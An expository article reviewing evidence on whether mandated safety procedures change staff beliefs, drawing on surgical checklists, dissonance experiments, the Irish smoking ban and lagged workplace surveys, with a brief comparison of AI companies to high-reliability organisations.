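# Do required safety procedures change what staff believe about safety? Evidence from aviation, nuclear power, hospitals and AI companies

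## What the question is and how it can be tested

A mandated procedure is a safety step that a law, a regulator, a parent body or an employer requires staff to carry out. One of the best known is the surgical safety checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. The WHO (2009) guidelines set out what should happen just before the first incision. Everyone in the operating theatre stops. People who have not met give their names and roles. One team member reads out the patient's name, the operation and the body part, and the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse each say whether they agree. Somebody confirms that the patient had antibiotics within the past hour. The surgeon says how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose, the anaesthetist and the nurses raise any concerns, and the team checks that any scans it needs are on display.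 The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) wants staff to read the items aloud rather than rely on memory, so that the whole team can hear them.

In England and Wales, the National Patient Safety Agency gave every hospital trust until February 2010 to adopt a version of the checklist. The current standard, NHS England's *Surgical/anaesthetic/maternity safety*, covers every patient who has a surgical procedure, even under local anaesthetic. A registered member of the team must record in the patient's notes that the checklist was used. An inspector can read those notes but can't see whether the surgeon thinks the pause is worthwhile.

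*Practical challenges of introducing WHO surgical checklist* (Vats, Vincent and colleagues, 2010) describes a pilot of the checklist in two theatres of a London hospital. Most nurses and anaesthetists supported it, but some consultant surgeons were unenthusiastic. Suppose one of those surgeons now has to take part in the checklist pause before every operation, several hundred times a year. The surgeon may come to value it, may still think it wastes a minute, or may dislike it more than before. Vats and colleagues thought the benefits would come only if everyone supported the change, which implies that hospitals should win staff over first.

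The answer affects how regulators should introduce a safety procedure. If belief tends to follow behaviour, they can require the procedure and wait for staff to come to believe in it. If belief has to come first, they also need to persuade staff, who will otherwise go through the steps without thinking about their purpose. If belief does not change at all, staff will follow the procedure only as long as someone checks that they do.

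### Attitude, climate, culture and conduct

A safety attitude is what a person believes and feels about the value of safety and of a particular safety practice. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agree with a statement. *A cross-sectional survey of the safety attitudes questionnaire subscale stress recognition* lists four such statements for operating-theatre staff, including "I am less effective at work when fatigued." Someone who strongly disagrees with that statement has less reason than most to want a second person to check a patient's antibiotics.

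Safety climate is the staff's shared perception of how much their organisation values safety. Researchers measure it with survey items about the workplace. *Hospital work environments affect the patient safety climate*, a Norwegian study, includes the items "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient" and "In this unit, it is difficult to discuss errors". Agreement with the second item counts against the unit. One person's answer is only an opinion, so researchers measure climate by combining the answers of everyone who works in the same place.

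Where staff are surveyed matters a good deal, because an average for a whole hospital can hide a unit where people are afraid to speak up. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, 2006) reported on 10,843 healthcare staff in 203 clinical areas, such as single intensive care units, in the United States, Britain and New Zealand. Overall, one respondent in five found it hard to speak up about a problem with a patient's care, but the share ranged from none in some units to half in others.

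Safety culture is deeper than safety climate. It consists of an organisation's lasting assumptions and habits about risk, and a questionnaire measures only its surface. Sexton and colleagues describe their instrument as giving a snapshot and point out that surveys generally cannot measure the behaviour, values and skills that are also part of culture. They also warn that some papers and organisations use "climate" and "culture" interchangeably. When a hospital or an airline announces that its safety culture has improved, the evidence is often a rise in questionnaire scores, which measure climate.

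Safety compliance means doing required safety tasks, and safety participation means voluntary safety activity beyond them, such as helping a colleague or raising a concern. A theatre nurse complies by running through the checklist and participates by stopping the surgeon over something that isn't on any list. Surveys often ask people to report their own behaviour. Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues (2022), in *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?*, asked German hospital staff on what percentage of occasions they disinfected their hands before an aseptic task such as changing a dressing, which is a question about compliance. A survey could measure participation by asking how often respondents had pointed out a hazard unprompted in the past month. Participation is a useful clue to belief because it is voluntary, though an ambitious employee might also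 speak up to be noticed.

### The possible orders of change

In belief-first change, people become convinced and their behaviour follows. For example, a surgeon reads a trial, or hears of a colleague who operated on the wrong knee, and starts to take the pause before surgery seriously. In behaviour-first change, the surgeon pauses because the hospital insists, and comes to believe in the practice later. The pause might catch an error, which is evidence that it helps. Or the surgeon might find it uncomfortable to do something every day while thinking it pointless, and ease that discomfort by coming to see the pause as useful.

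Belief and behaviour may also reinforce each other. For example, a mildly willing team does the checks with some care, catches a missing antibiotic, and takes more care the next week. A team that doubts the checks can go through the items carelessly, find no problems, and conclude that there were none.

Another possible result is behaviour without belief, in which staff perform the procedure for years without changing their opinion of it. The requirement can also cause backlash, in which the order itself makes people think worse of the practice, perhaps because they take it as an insult to their competence. When a training course shifts attitudes in the opposite direction from the one intended, researchers call it a boomerang effect.

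All of these can happen at once in one operating theatre, and a team average will blur them. Much may depend on prior safety commitment, meaning how strongly the person or organisation valued safety before the requirement arrived. The nurses in the London pilot who liked the checklist from the beginning had little room to become keener. Unchanged attitude scores among them would therefore be no evidence against behaviour-first change, but the same result among the reluctant surgeons would be fairly strong evidence against it.

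### Kelman's three processes

A surgeon who believes in the checklist and one who merely puts up with it may behave the same way on any given morning. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman worked out when their behavior should differ. His 1961 paper, *Processes of Opinion Change*, distinguished three ways a person can accept influence from someone else.

Compliance, in Kelman's sense, means going along to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid a penalty or disapproval. The person says or does what is expected, whatever they privately think, but only when whoever holds the power is watching or likely to find out. Identification means adopting a behaviour because it belongs to a relationship or role that is part of one's self-image. A trainee surgeon might run the checklist with conviction because an admired consultant does, or because good trainees do. The belief is real, but it stays tied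 to the role and has little connection to the trainee's other values. Internalisation means adopting a behaviour because its content fits one's own values. Someone who has internalised a rule agrees with its purpose and follows it whenever those values are at stake, watched or not, though a competing value such as speed may sometimes take priority.

The processes also differ in what ends the behaviour. The surgeon who was only complying will stop using the checklist when the audits end. The trainee may stop after moving to a hospital where the consultants skip it. A surgeon who has internalised the checklist will stop if convinced that it does not protect patients.

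Kelman uses "compliance" to mean a motive, but "safety compliance" refers to conduct, so a nurse who follows every safety procedure could be acting from any of the three motives.

Kelman arrived at the scheme partly through experiments, which he looks back on in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). In one, published in 1953, seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that went against their own views and then wrote essays on the subject. The experimenter pressed some of them hard to support the message, with firm instructions and an assured reward, and left others much freer. The pupils under pressure conformed most in their essays, but the freer pupils changed their opinions most, as measured by questionnaires before and after. This was true even of the freer pupils whose essays had disagreed with the message.

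A second experiment, from 1958, tested the three processes directly. Black college freshmen heard a recorded interview about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. To different groups, the speaker came across as having power over rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. Each student filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would see, one that only reminded them of the speaker, and one with no link to the speaker. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a changed opinion only when that speaker would see their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed a change when they had the speaker in mind, and those who had heard the credible speaker showed a change on all three questionnaires.

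Mandated procedures may produce both compliance and internalisation. An order that is backed by penalties and leaves staff no choice has the features Kelman links to compliance. But the body issuing it may also be credible and may explain how the procedure serves something staff already care about, which favours internalisation. A hospital, for example, can both threaten discipline and show its surgeons the infection figures. Kelman notes that the processes rarely occur in pure form and that the original model dealt with a single persuasive message. An experiment in which students heard one tape cannot establish whether compliance turns into internalisation over years of daily practice, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

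### What evidence could tell the orders apart

A single survey cannot show whether beliefs or behaviour changed first. Suppose researchers find that staff in operating theatres that use the checklist thoroughly also think well of it. Either kind of change could produce that pattern, and so could a good head of department who hires careful people and makes the place pleasant to work in. Researchers need at least one measurement from before the requirement, ideally from before its announcement, since people may shift their views while the requirement is still being debated. With several rounds of measurement, they can see which changed first. A lagged study measures both beliefs and behaviour at two or more times to see whether earlier beliefs predict later changes in behaviour, or the reverse.

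Before-and-after figures don't show what would have happened without the requirement. Staff attitudes to surgical checks may improve because a scandal is in the newspapers or because a new trial has been published. A comparison with similar hospitals that don't have the requirement shows how much of the change is due to other causes like these, and it is most convincing when the requirement is assigned to hospitals at random.

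Behaviour needs to be measured separately, preferably by someone other than the person being studied. Lamping and colleagues compared self-reports with direct observation in the same hospitals. Physicians estimated that they disinfected their hands on 93% of occasions before an aseptic task, but observers on ward rounds saw them do it on 32%. Nurses also estimated 93%, and observers saw 56%. Both groups exaggerated, and their self-reports did not show the large difference between the two professions. The survey had a response rate of about 30%, and the people observed were not necessarily the people who answered, so the exact size of the gap between self-reports and observation is uncertain, but the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain much of it.

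Official records can mislead in the same way. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the electronic notes of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen theatre with video and sound recordings. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the notes, but only 47% according to the recordings. The pause before incision took place in all 45 operations, typically for about 40 seconds, so a yes-or-no count would have shown full compliance with that step. But fidelity, meaning how completely people carry out a procedure as designed, was low. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a silent check scored as a missed one. However, the staff knew about the recording and had agreed to it, which if anything should have improved their performance.

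People can behave very differently when they are watched. A World Bank blog post describes a study in Tanzania by Leonard and Masatu (2006), who used patients' reports to track the quality of clinicians' consultations over a day. Quality was roughly steady until the research team arrived, then rose sharply. This effect makes the normal standard of care harder to measure, but comparing watched with unwatched behaviour can help show what people believe, because compliance in Kelman's sense should fade when the observer leaves and internalised behaviour should not.

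However, low fidelity is an ambiguous sign of what staff believe. Kelman expected people who internalise advice to adapt it to their circumstances, and NHS England lets hospitals add to and adapt the checklist. A team that drops two irrelevant items and discusses the rest properly may believe in the checklist more than a team that recites all of it. Positive attitudes don't prove good practice either. *Attitudes Toward Patient Safety in Operating Rooms*, a French survey of operating-room staff, found positive attitudes to teamwork, but more than a third of respondents said that people in their theatres did not strictly follow procedures.

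### How turnover can imitate a change of mind

The last requirement is to follow the same people over time. In a hypothetical surgical department, ten members rate the statement "The checklist makes operations safer" from 1 to 5. Six supporters answer 4 and four sceptics answer 2. The hospital then makes the checklist compulsory. Over the next year, three sceptics leave, and the department hires three younger people who trained with the checklist and answer 4.

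| | Before the requirement | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Six supporters who stay | 4 each | 4 each |
| One sceptic who stays | 2 | 2 |
| Three sceptics who leave | 2 each | – |
| Three recruits | – | 4 each |
| Average of the whole department | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Average of the seven who stay | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The department's average has risen by 0.6 points, although nobody has changed their mind. A report to the hospital board would probably present the rise as growing acceptance. This mistake is easy to make because many workplace surveys are anonymous, so the analyst can compare only the two averages.

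A comparison group does not necessarily help. If the sceptics left because of the checklist, departments without one will have kept their sceptics, and the full 0.6 will look like an effect of the requirement. In a sense it is, but the average rose because sceptics left, not because they were persuaded, so a regulator could not expect the same result where staff cannot easily leave.

Staff turnover can also hide a real change in beliefs. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, teaches this problem using the example of a school-feeding programme. The meals make children heavier, but they also bring the weakest and lightest children back to school, so researchers who weigh whoever is in class will underestimate the benefit. Similarly, if a hospital persuaded half its surgeons but also hired doubters from elsewhere, the average belief might not change.

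Following the same people removes the error but creates other problems. The people who stay may be those who found the procedure easiest to live with, so their answers are a poor guide to how it affected those who left. If turnover is high, there may also be few people left to follow. In one five-month safety trial on construction sites, about half of the workers present at the start had moved on within a month.

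### High-reliability organisations

What researchers call high-reliability organisations rank highest on the scale of prior safety commitment. They run hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than their risks would suggest. Sexton and colleagues give nuclear power, naval aircraft carriers and NASA as examples of industries with this reputation, although NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 after people there had played down damage to it as a routine tile problem. Researchers say that staff in such organisations treat a near miss as a warning rather than as proof that the system works, distrust simple explanations, and in an emergency let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. Some people who worry about advanced AI hold AI companies to this standard, because they think that one failure of a very capable system could be catastrophic, and because these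 companies come out of a software industry where engineers can release a faulty product and fix it the next day. The comparison is imperfect because reactor operators have a fairly settled idea of what a dangerous state looks like, while AI developers have no agreed safety protocol of that kind, which makes it easier for their staff to regard any particular rule as paperwork. An AI company could copy a nuclear plant's reporting rules within weeks, but its staff would come to worry about small failures as reactor operators do only if behaviour-first change works, or if something else had already convinced them.

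## Experiments on whether people come to believe in what they were made to do

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run laboratory experiments on whether changing what people do changes what they believe, usually by getting students to say or write something they disagree with and then asking what they think. Unlike researchers who survey hospital staff, the experimenters decide who performs the act and how hard to press them. For most of that time, the theory behind the experiments implied that people come to believe in what they do mainly when nobody has obviously made them do it, which was discouraging for regulators.

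### Dissonance and self-perception

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when they hold two thoughts that clash. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, apply the idea to someone who has been pressured into saying the opposite of what they believe. Knowing what they said clashes with their belief but fits with any reason they had for saying it, such as a reward or a threat. The dissonance depends on D/(D + C), where D is the sum of the clashing thoughts and C the sum of the fitting ones, so stronger reasons for speaking reduce it. The person can't unsay the words, but can get rid of the discomfort by changing the belief.

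The reluctant surgeon thinks the checklist pause is a waste of time but does it anyway. The theory has no units, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If the clash between belief and behaviour counts for 4 and a colleague has merely asked nicely, the reasons for going along might count for 1, which makes the dissonance 4/5, or 0.8. If the hospital audits every operation and disciplines anyone who skips the pause, the reasons might count for 12, and the dissonance falls to 4/16, or 0.25. The surgeon then has a good explanation for pausing and little need to start believing in it. Belief should therefore change most when the pressure is only just enough to produce the behaviour.

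In the 1960s, Daryl Bem proposed a rival explanation, self-perception theory, that does not depend on discomfort. Bem argued that people often infer their own attitudes as an onlooker would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. An onlooker who sees a surgeon pause will conclude that the surgeon values the pause, unless the onlooker knows that the hospital requires it. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who is required to pause will infer very little about their own attitude from doing so. This kind of inference matters most to people who have no firm opinion yet, so it should affect a new trainee more than a consultant who has long disliked checklists.

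Both Festinger's and Bem's theories predict that a compelled act will change belief little. In Festinger's account, the order removes the discomfort that would otherwise prompt the change, and in Bem's, people can't infer what they think from an act they were ordered to do. But under both theories, belief could still change through what people choose to do beyond the requirement. For example, a hospital can order a surgeon to pause, but a surgeon who uses the pause to ask the anaesthetist an extra question has chosen to do that.

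### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction on 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it again, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then explained, falsely, that the study was about expectations, that a hired student normally told the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable, and that this student couldn't come that day. The experimenter offered some participants one dollar to stand in and others twenty, which was a lot of money in the 1950s. A control group received no such request.

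The "next participant" was a young woman working for the researchers. Most of the students assured her that the tasks were interesting. An interviewer who did not know which group each student was in then asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The control group's average rating was −0.45. The students who had lied for twenty dollars averaged −0.05, which was not significantly different from the control group, and those who had lied for one dollar averaged +1.35.

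An older explanation of such changes was that people who have to argue for a position think up good arguments and convince themselves. To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations and had two people rate them without knowing how much each student had been paid. The students paid twenty dollars scored slightly higher on all five ratings, including persuasiveness, so the students paid one dollar had not simply tried harder.

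The result agrees with Kelman's comic-book experiment, in which the pupils under less pressure changed their opinions more. Festinger and Carlsmith thought that experiment inconclusive because the share of pupils who did as asked had varied with the reward, so the groups were no longer comparable. Their own study has a milder version of the same problem. They discarded 11 students, seven of them from the one-dollar group, and two of those seven had told the woman that the tasks were really boring. Students who rebel are probably the hardest to persuade, and leaving them out makes the one-dollar group look more persuadable. Only 20 students remained in each group. The students were also free to refuse, and three turned the money down. The experiment compares a small bribe with a large one, which is a different kind of pressure from a regulator's order.

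### A test in 39 laboratories

Later researchers stopped paying participants and instead varied how free they were to refuse. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues) recounts that researchers came to see free choice as necessary for this kind of attitude change. The evidence for this was weaker than the number of experiments suggested, because the experiments were small. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) collected 104 experiments of this type and found a median of 13.5 participants per group. Detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology takes about 86 per group, and none of the 104 had that many.

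*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The researchers fixed the design and main analyses before collecting data. In nearly all the laboratories, the students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments. They had up to five minutes to write.

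The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. The experimenter asked the first group to write only in favour of higher fees, but reminded them that this was completely up to them, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. The second group was given the same essay, and the experimenter simply told them to begin. The third group was as free to refuse as the first, but wrote about other policies the university might look into. Most students had given their opinion on fees at least a week earlier.

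| Average on a scale from 1 to 9 | Asked to argue for higher fees | Told to argue for higher fees | Asked to write on other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees, before | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for higher fees, after | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change among those who answered twice | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |

Students who were free to refuse felt freer, but their opinions changed no more than those of students who were simply told what to do. The difference was about 0.02 standard deviations, and the margin of error makes a difference much above 0.1 unlikely. Vaidis and colleagues based their design on a small 1983 experiment that had reported an effect of 2.4.

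Arguing for higher fees moved students' opinions about half a point further than writing on another subject did, or 0.31 standard deviations. The effect was small, and the average student remained firmly against higher fees. The full-point change in the first two groups overstates the effect, because students who wrote on another subject also moved by 0.47 points. Most students had started near the bottom of the scale, where there is little room to move except up.

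This result counts against the claim that compulsion blocks belief change. If an order were enough to explain the act, as both theories hold, the students who received one should have changed less. However, being told to begin is weak compulsion. Two dissonance researchers, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, objected that the students in that group still felt moderately free, averaging 4.44 on a nine-point scale, and so may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues reply that nine earlier experiments had reported even more freedom in their low-choice groups, yet researchers had still counted the results as support for dissonance theory. That is a fair answer to defenders of the old experiments, but it doesn't show how people respond to a regulator's orders, which come with inspections and penalties that neither the old experiments nor the new one included.

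Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the same data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, grouping the essay writers by how free they said they had felt, regardless of what the experimenter had told them. Only those who reported high freedom had moved towards the position they argued in their essays. But the students rated their freedom after writing. A student who strongly opposed higher fees may have resented the essay, reported less freedom and kept the same opinion, in which case the strength of the original opinion explains both answers.

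Military conscription is closer to real compulsion. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, concludes from studies of conscription that coerced service did not produce attitudes that justified it. It treats this as evidence against dissonance theory, but the original theory would predict little change, because conscripts have a very strong external justification for serving. Whichever theory is right, the finding is discouraging for a regulator who hopes that required procedures will change beliefs.

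It is unclear why writing the essay changed students' views. Those who argued for higher fees reported more discomfort and much more inner conflict than those who wrote on other subjects, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who had freely agreed to write, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to higher fees afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort caused the change. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out that students persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. If that is the explanation, the experiment has little relevance to a surgeon who reads out a list, since nobody asks the surgeon to argue for it. It would be more relevant to a training course in which staff have to explain why a procedure exists.

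### Why an order might backfire

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, gives a different reason to worry about orders. It holds that people need to feel that their actions are their own, and that heavy control frustrates this need. The theory separates controlled motivation, in which people act because of rewards, threats or guilt, from autonomous motivation, in which they act out of interest or because they agree with the purpose. This distinction is close to Kelman's between compliance and internalisation. People can still come to accept an imposed rule as their own if whoever imposes it explains its purpose, admits that it is a nuisance and gives them some say in how to carry it out.

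The two theories imply different advice for a hospital. According to dissonance theory, each outside reason to obey reduces the pressure on staff to change their minds, so the hospital should push only as hard as it needs to get the pause done. According to self-determination theory, a firm requirement is less of a problem, as long as staff understand it and have some control over the details.

Reactance theory, which Jack Brehm set out in 1966, holds that people who lose a freedom want it back and may value the forbidden option more than they did before. It predicts that people under orders will turn against the required behavior, whereas dissonance and self-perception theories predict at worst that their opinions will stay the same. Reactance may help explain the boomerang effect that some airline pilots showed after compulsory teamwork training.

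The replication shows no sign of reactance, since the students who had no say became more favourable to higher fees. But they only had to write for five minutes, and a consultant who has started operations the same way for thirty years has more reason to resent being made to change.

### The Irish smoking ban

A smoking ban removes a freedom that smokers use many times a day, so it is a good case for studying resistance. On 29 March 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all workplaces, including pubs and restaurants, with few exemptions and no smoking rooms. Fong, Hyland and colleagues (2006), in *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support*, interviewed 769 Irish smokers by telephone two to four months before the ban and again eight to nine months after it. They did the same with 416 smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law at the time.

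Behaviour changed almost completely. Before the ban, 98% of Irish smokers had seen people smoking on their last visit to a pub, and afterwards 5% had. In the UK the figure went from 98% to 97%. Opinion moved as well, though less far:

| Irish smokers who wanted a total ban in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 43% | 67% |
| Restaurants | 45% | 77% |
| Pubs and bars | 13% | 46% |

Support rose in all seven kinds of venue that Fong and colleagues report, and by more than in the UK in each. The answers depended on the wording. The table's figures come from a question that also offered a partial ban. When the interviewers asked directly about the total ban in pubs, 64% of Irish smokers supported it, against 25% in the UK.

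The same people were interviewed both times, so turnover cannot have produced the rise in support. About three in ten of the original sample dropped out, but they had smoked about as much as the others and were no less inclined to quit. The comparison still has two weaknesses. The first interviews took place after the government had announced the law, when the argument over it may have made support unusually low. Some of the smokers had also quit by the second interview, which would make them more likely to support a ban.

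Fong and colleagues link the rise to the finding in social psychology that attitudes often follow behaviour. Attitudes did follow behaviour here, but self-justification of the kind Festinger described is probably only part of the cause, because non-smokers, who had no habit to give up, changed their minds too. Pursell, Allwright and colleagues (2007), in *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions*, followed 220 Irish bar workers through the same ban. Support rose from 39% to 67% among smokers and from 69% to 81% among non-smokers. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* reports a similar pattern in France, where support for smoke-free workplaces rose from 42% before the law to 69% at the second follow-up among smokers, and from 53% to 73% among non-smokers.

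The bar workers' other answers suggest that many had learned from experience. Before the ban, 78% expected to find smoke-free bars more comfortable, and afterwards 91% did. The share who thought the ban kept customers away also rose, from 42% to 63%. People who were only trying to feel better about a rule they had to obey would have had reason to play down its drawbacks, but these workers saw more harm to business than they had expected and still supported the ban. The study had no comparison group and relied largely on volunteers, and smokers were more likely to drop out. The size of the rise is therefore less certain than the Irish smokers' figures.

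A new law may do little to change the views of people who already had rules. *Lessons from an Evaluation of a Provincial-Level Smoking Control Policy in Shanghai* found that employees' support for a total workplace smoking ban rose from 76% to 87% after a new law. Support changed most among hotel staff, who had worked with almost no smoking restrictions before the law. It did not change significantly among hospital staff, who already had rules and mostly approved of them. The questionnaires were anonymous, so some of the rise could reflect a change in who answered.

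### From essays and pubs to daily procedures

Students in these experiments write one essay and give their opinion minutes later, whereas a theatre nurse goes through the checklist several times a day for years. That leaves far more time for belief to grow, but also for the words to become a routine that nobody listens to. The experiments can't show which is more likely. The students also have to argue against their own interests, while few surgeons oppose giving antibiotics on time. Surgeons who object usually object to the checklist itself, and a good experience with it could change their minds more easily than writing an essay could make a student want higher fees.

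The smoking ban is a better guide, since it is a real workplace safety law, backed by penalties, that changed what people did every day. But it is an unusually favourable case, because everyone in a pub can tell whether someone is smoking. A surgical team can rush through the pause and still record it as complete, in which case its members have hardly tried the procedure they are supposed to come to believe in.

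The benefits of a smoking ban are also easier to notice than those of a safety procedure. A barman breathes cleaner air on the first evening of a ban, while a surgical team has to wait until its checklist catches a problem. Staff who guard against very rare disasters may follow a procedure for their whole career without seeing it prevent anything.

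## Surveys that follow the same workers over time

Surveys can follow staff through years of daily procedures, but most question them only once. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, pooled earlier studies and found that safety knowledge and safety motivation had the strongest links with safe behaviour, closely followed by safety climate. Safety motivation is people's willingness to put effort into safety and how worthwhile they think it is, so it is close to a safety attitude. Larsson Tholén, Pousette and Törner (2013), in *Causal relations between psychosocial conditions, safety climate and safety behaviour*, point out that such reviews rely largely on one-time surveys, which leave it unclear what causes what.

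### How lagged regression works

Researchers usually analyse a lagged study by fitting two equations:

Later attitude = a × earlier attitude + b × earlier behaviour + error

Later behaviour = c × earlier behaviour + d × earlier attitude + error

All scores are in standard deviations from the average. Behaviour-first change would produce a positive b and belief-first change would produce a positive d, and both can be positive at once.

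Suppose two nurses have the same attitude score in the first survey, but one does one standard deviation more safety work than the other. If b is 0.2, the equation predicts that her attitude score in the second survey will be 0.2 standard deviations higher than her colleague's. The equation has to include the earlier attitude because people who behave safely usually valued safety beforehand, and most of them still will two years later. Without it, behaviour would seem to shape attitudes even if it had no influence.

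With only two predictors, anyone can work out b from three published correlations:

b = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / (1 − r₃²)

Here r₁ is the correlation between earlier behaviour and later attitude, r₂ the correlation between earlier and later attitude, and r₃ the correlation between behaviour and attitude in the first survey.

A positive b does not prove that behaviour changed beliefs. A new supervisor might get a ward's staff to do more safety work just before the first survey, then persuade them over the following year that it matters. The behaviour would change first, but the supervisor would have caused both changes.

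Random error in questionnaires can also produce a positive b when behaviour has no effect on attitudes. For example, if nobody's attitude changes, random error alone might lower the correlation between two rounds of the same questionnaire from 1 to 0.8. If behaviour has a correlation of 0.5 with people's true attitudes, the formula then gives a b of about 0.11, because behaviour holds information about those attitudes that the first questionnaire missed.

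Timing can also hide a real effect. If staff come to accept a procedure within a month but are first surveyed after a year, their "earlier attitude" already includes the change, and b will be close to zero. In most of these studies, researchers compare people who follow the existing rules more or less closely. Nobody introduces a new requirement between the surveys, so the results are only indirect evidence about what happens when a regulator does.

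### An Australian hospital, 1997 to 1999

The psychologists Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin published the best-known study of this kind, *A study of the lagged relationships among safety climate, safety motivation, safety behavior, and accidents*, in 2006. They surveyed 135 staff of an Australian hospital in 1997 and again in 1999, asking about safety climate, safety motivation and the two kinds of safety behaviour: compliance with required tasks and voluntary participation.

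Members of groups that rated the safety climate well in 1997 tended to become more motivated by 1999. People with higher motivation in 1997 went on to participate more, but not to comply more. These results fit belief-first change, at least for voluntary behaviour. But Neal and Griffin also found, unexpectedly, that people who participated more in 1997 had become more motivated by 1999.

Applying the two-predictor formula to the published correlations gives a rough idea of the sizes of these relationships. This calculation is simpler than the published model, which accounted for more variables. Earlier participation predicts later motivation at about 0.22, and earlier motivation predicts later participation at about 0.15. Earlier compliance predicts later motivation at about zero.

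The difference between participation and compliance matters here because a regulator can only require compliance. Bem's self-perception theory would explain the difference, since a nurse who volunteers for the safety committee can't attribute that choice to a rule. If that explanation is right, carrying out a mandated procedure won't by itself make staff value safety. Making the voluntary activities compulsory wouldn't help, because they would then become compliance too.

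Another explanation is that participation partly reflects how much people care, so it may have captured motivation that a short questionnaire missed in 1997. In that case, some or all of the 0.22 is the kind of false effect described above.

The sample is also small. With 135 people, the margin of error on each coefficient is roughly 0.15 either way, so the study cannot show that participation affects motivation more than motivation affects participation. Another weakness is that the staff reported their own behaviour. Such reports can be far from the truth, as with the German hospital workers who overestimated how often they disinfected their hands. Exaggeration is probably worse for required tasks, because people know they ought to be doing them. If nearly everyone claims to comply, the compliance score will barely distinguish those who do from those who don't, so it could hardly predict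 anything.

### The same calculation on newer data

For *Uncovering Pathways to Occupational Health and Safety (OHS)*, Akbari, Brough and Chan (2026) surveyed workers three times between September 2024 and May 2025, using questions from Neal and Griffin's work. They recruited 504 people through Prolific, a website that finds research participants, and 342 completed all three rounds. Seven in ten had white-collar jobs.

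Akbari and colleagues mainly studied leadership and job demands, and did not test whether behaviour predicts later motivation. But they published the correlations needed for a rough estimate. Compliance in the first round had a correlation of 0.39 with motivation in the third. First-round motivation had a correlation of 0.62 with third-round motivation and 0.41 with first-round compliance. The formula gives (0.39 − 0.62 × 0.41) / (1 − 0.41²), or about 0.16.

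| Simplified calculation | Neal and Griffin | Akbari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier participation to later motivation | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Earlier compliance to later motivation | about 0 | 0.16 |
| Earlier motivation to later participation | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The newer data reverses the pattern, with compliance predicting later motivation and participation barely predicting it. Motivation also predicts later compliance, at 0.29, an effect Neal and Griffin did not find. The margin of error is about 0.09 either way, so 0.16 is probably not due to chance alone, but it is not much larger than the 0.11 that an imperfect questionnaire produced in the invented example.

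The newer figures make it hard to claim with confidence that voluntary safety behaviour builds belief and required behaviour doesn't. That claim rests on 135 people, and the first larger dataset available does not show the same pattern. The newer figures don't refute the claim, though, because they come from a mostly office-based online panel over eight months, while the older ones come from a hospital over two years. The newer participants also had little room to become more motivated, since they began with an average of 13.0 out of 15.

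The evidence for climate is somewhat stronger. Akbari and colleagues measured psychosocial safety climate, or how far staff think their employer protects their psychological health. Workers who rated it highly in the second round reported more participation in the third. The links with later motivation and compliance were weaker. This roughly agrees with Neal and Griffin's finding that a good climate comes before a change in individuals, though neither study shows how a manager can create one.

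### Tunnel workers in Sweden

Larsson Tholén and colleagues used four rounds of survey data, collected about seven months apart, from a project to build a road tunnel under a Swedish city. Two rounds can't show whether an effect is consistent. The researchers analysed answers from 289 people who took part at least twice. Most of the behaviour questions were about compliance, such as how often people used all the prescribed safety equipment, whatever the situation.

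Over all three intervals between surveys, workers who rated the safety climate more highly in one survey reported safer behaviour in the next. Safer behaviour predicted a better view of the climate over only one interval, from the second survey to the third. For required behaviour, then, perceptions predicted later behaviour more often than the reverse. But these were mainly perceptions of managers and workmates, and a worker can believe that management takes safety seriously while thinking that a required precaution, such as wearing goggles, is pointless.

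Larsson Tholén and colleagues also kept a diary of events on the site, which most lagged studies don't have. Between the second and third surveys, a pay dispute led a quarter of the largest contractor's workforce to leave. Behaviour seemed to affect climate in that same interval. If the crews that cut corners were also on the worst terms with management, the dispute could have worsened their view of the safety climate even if their earlier behaviour had no effect on it. Later, water burst into one of the work areas and stopped the job. Questionnaire scores alone would not have revealed either event.

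### Measuring behaviour by observation

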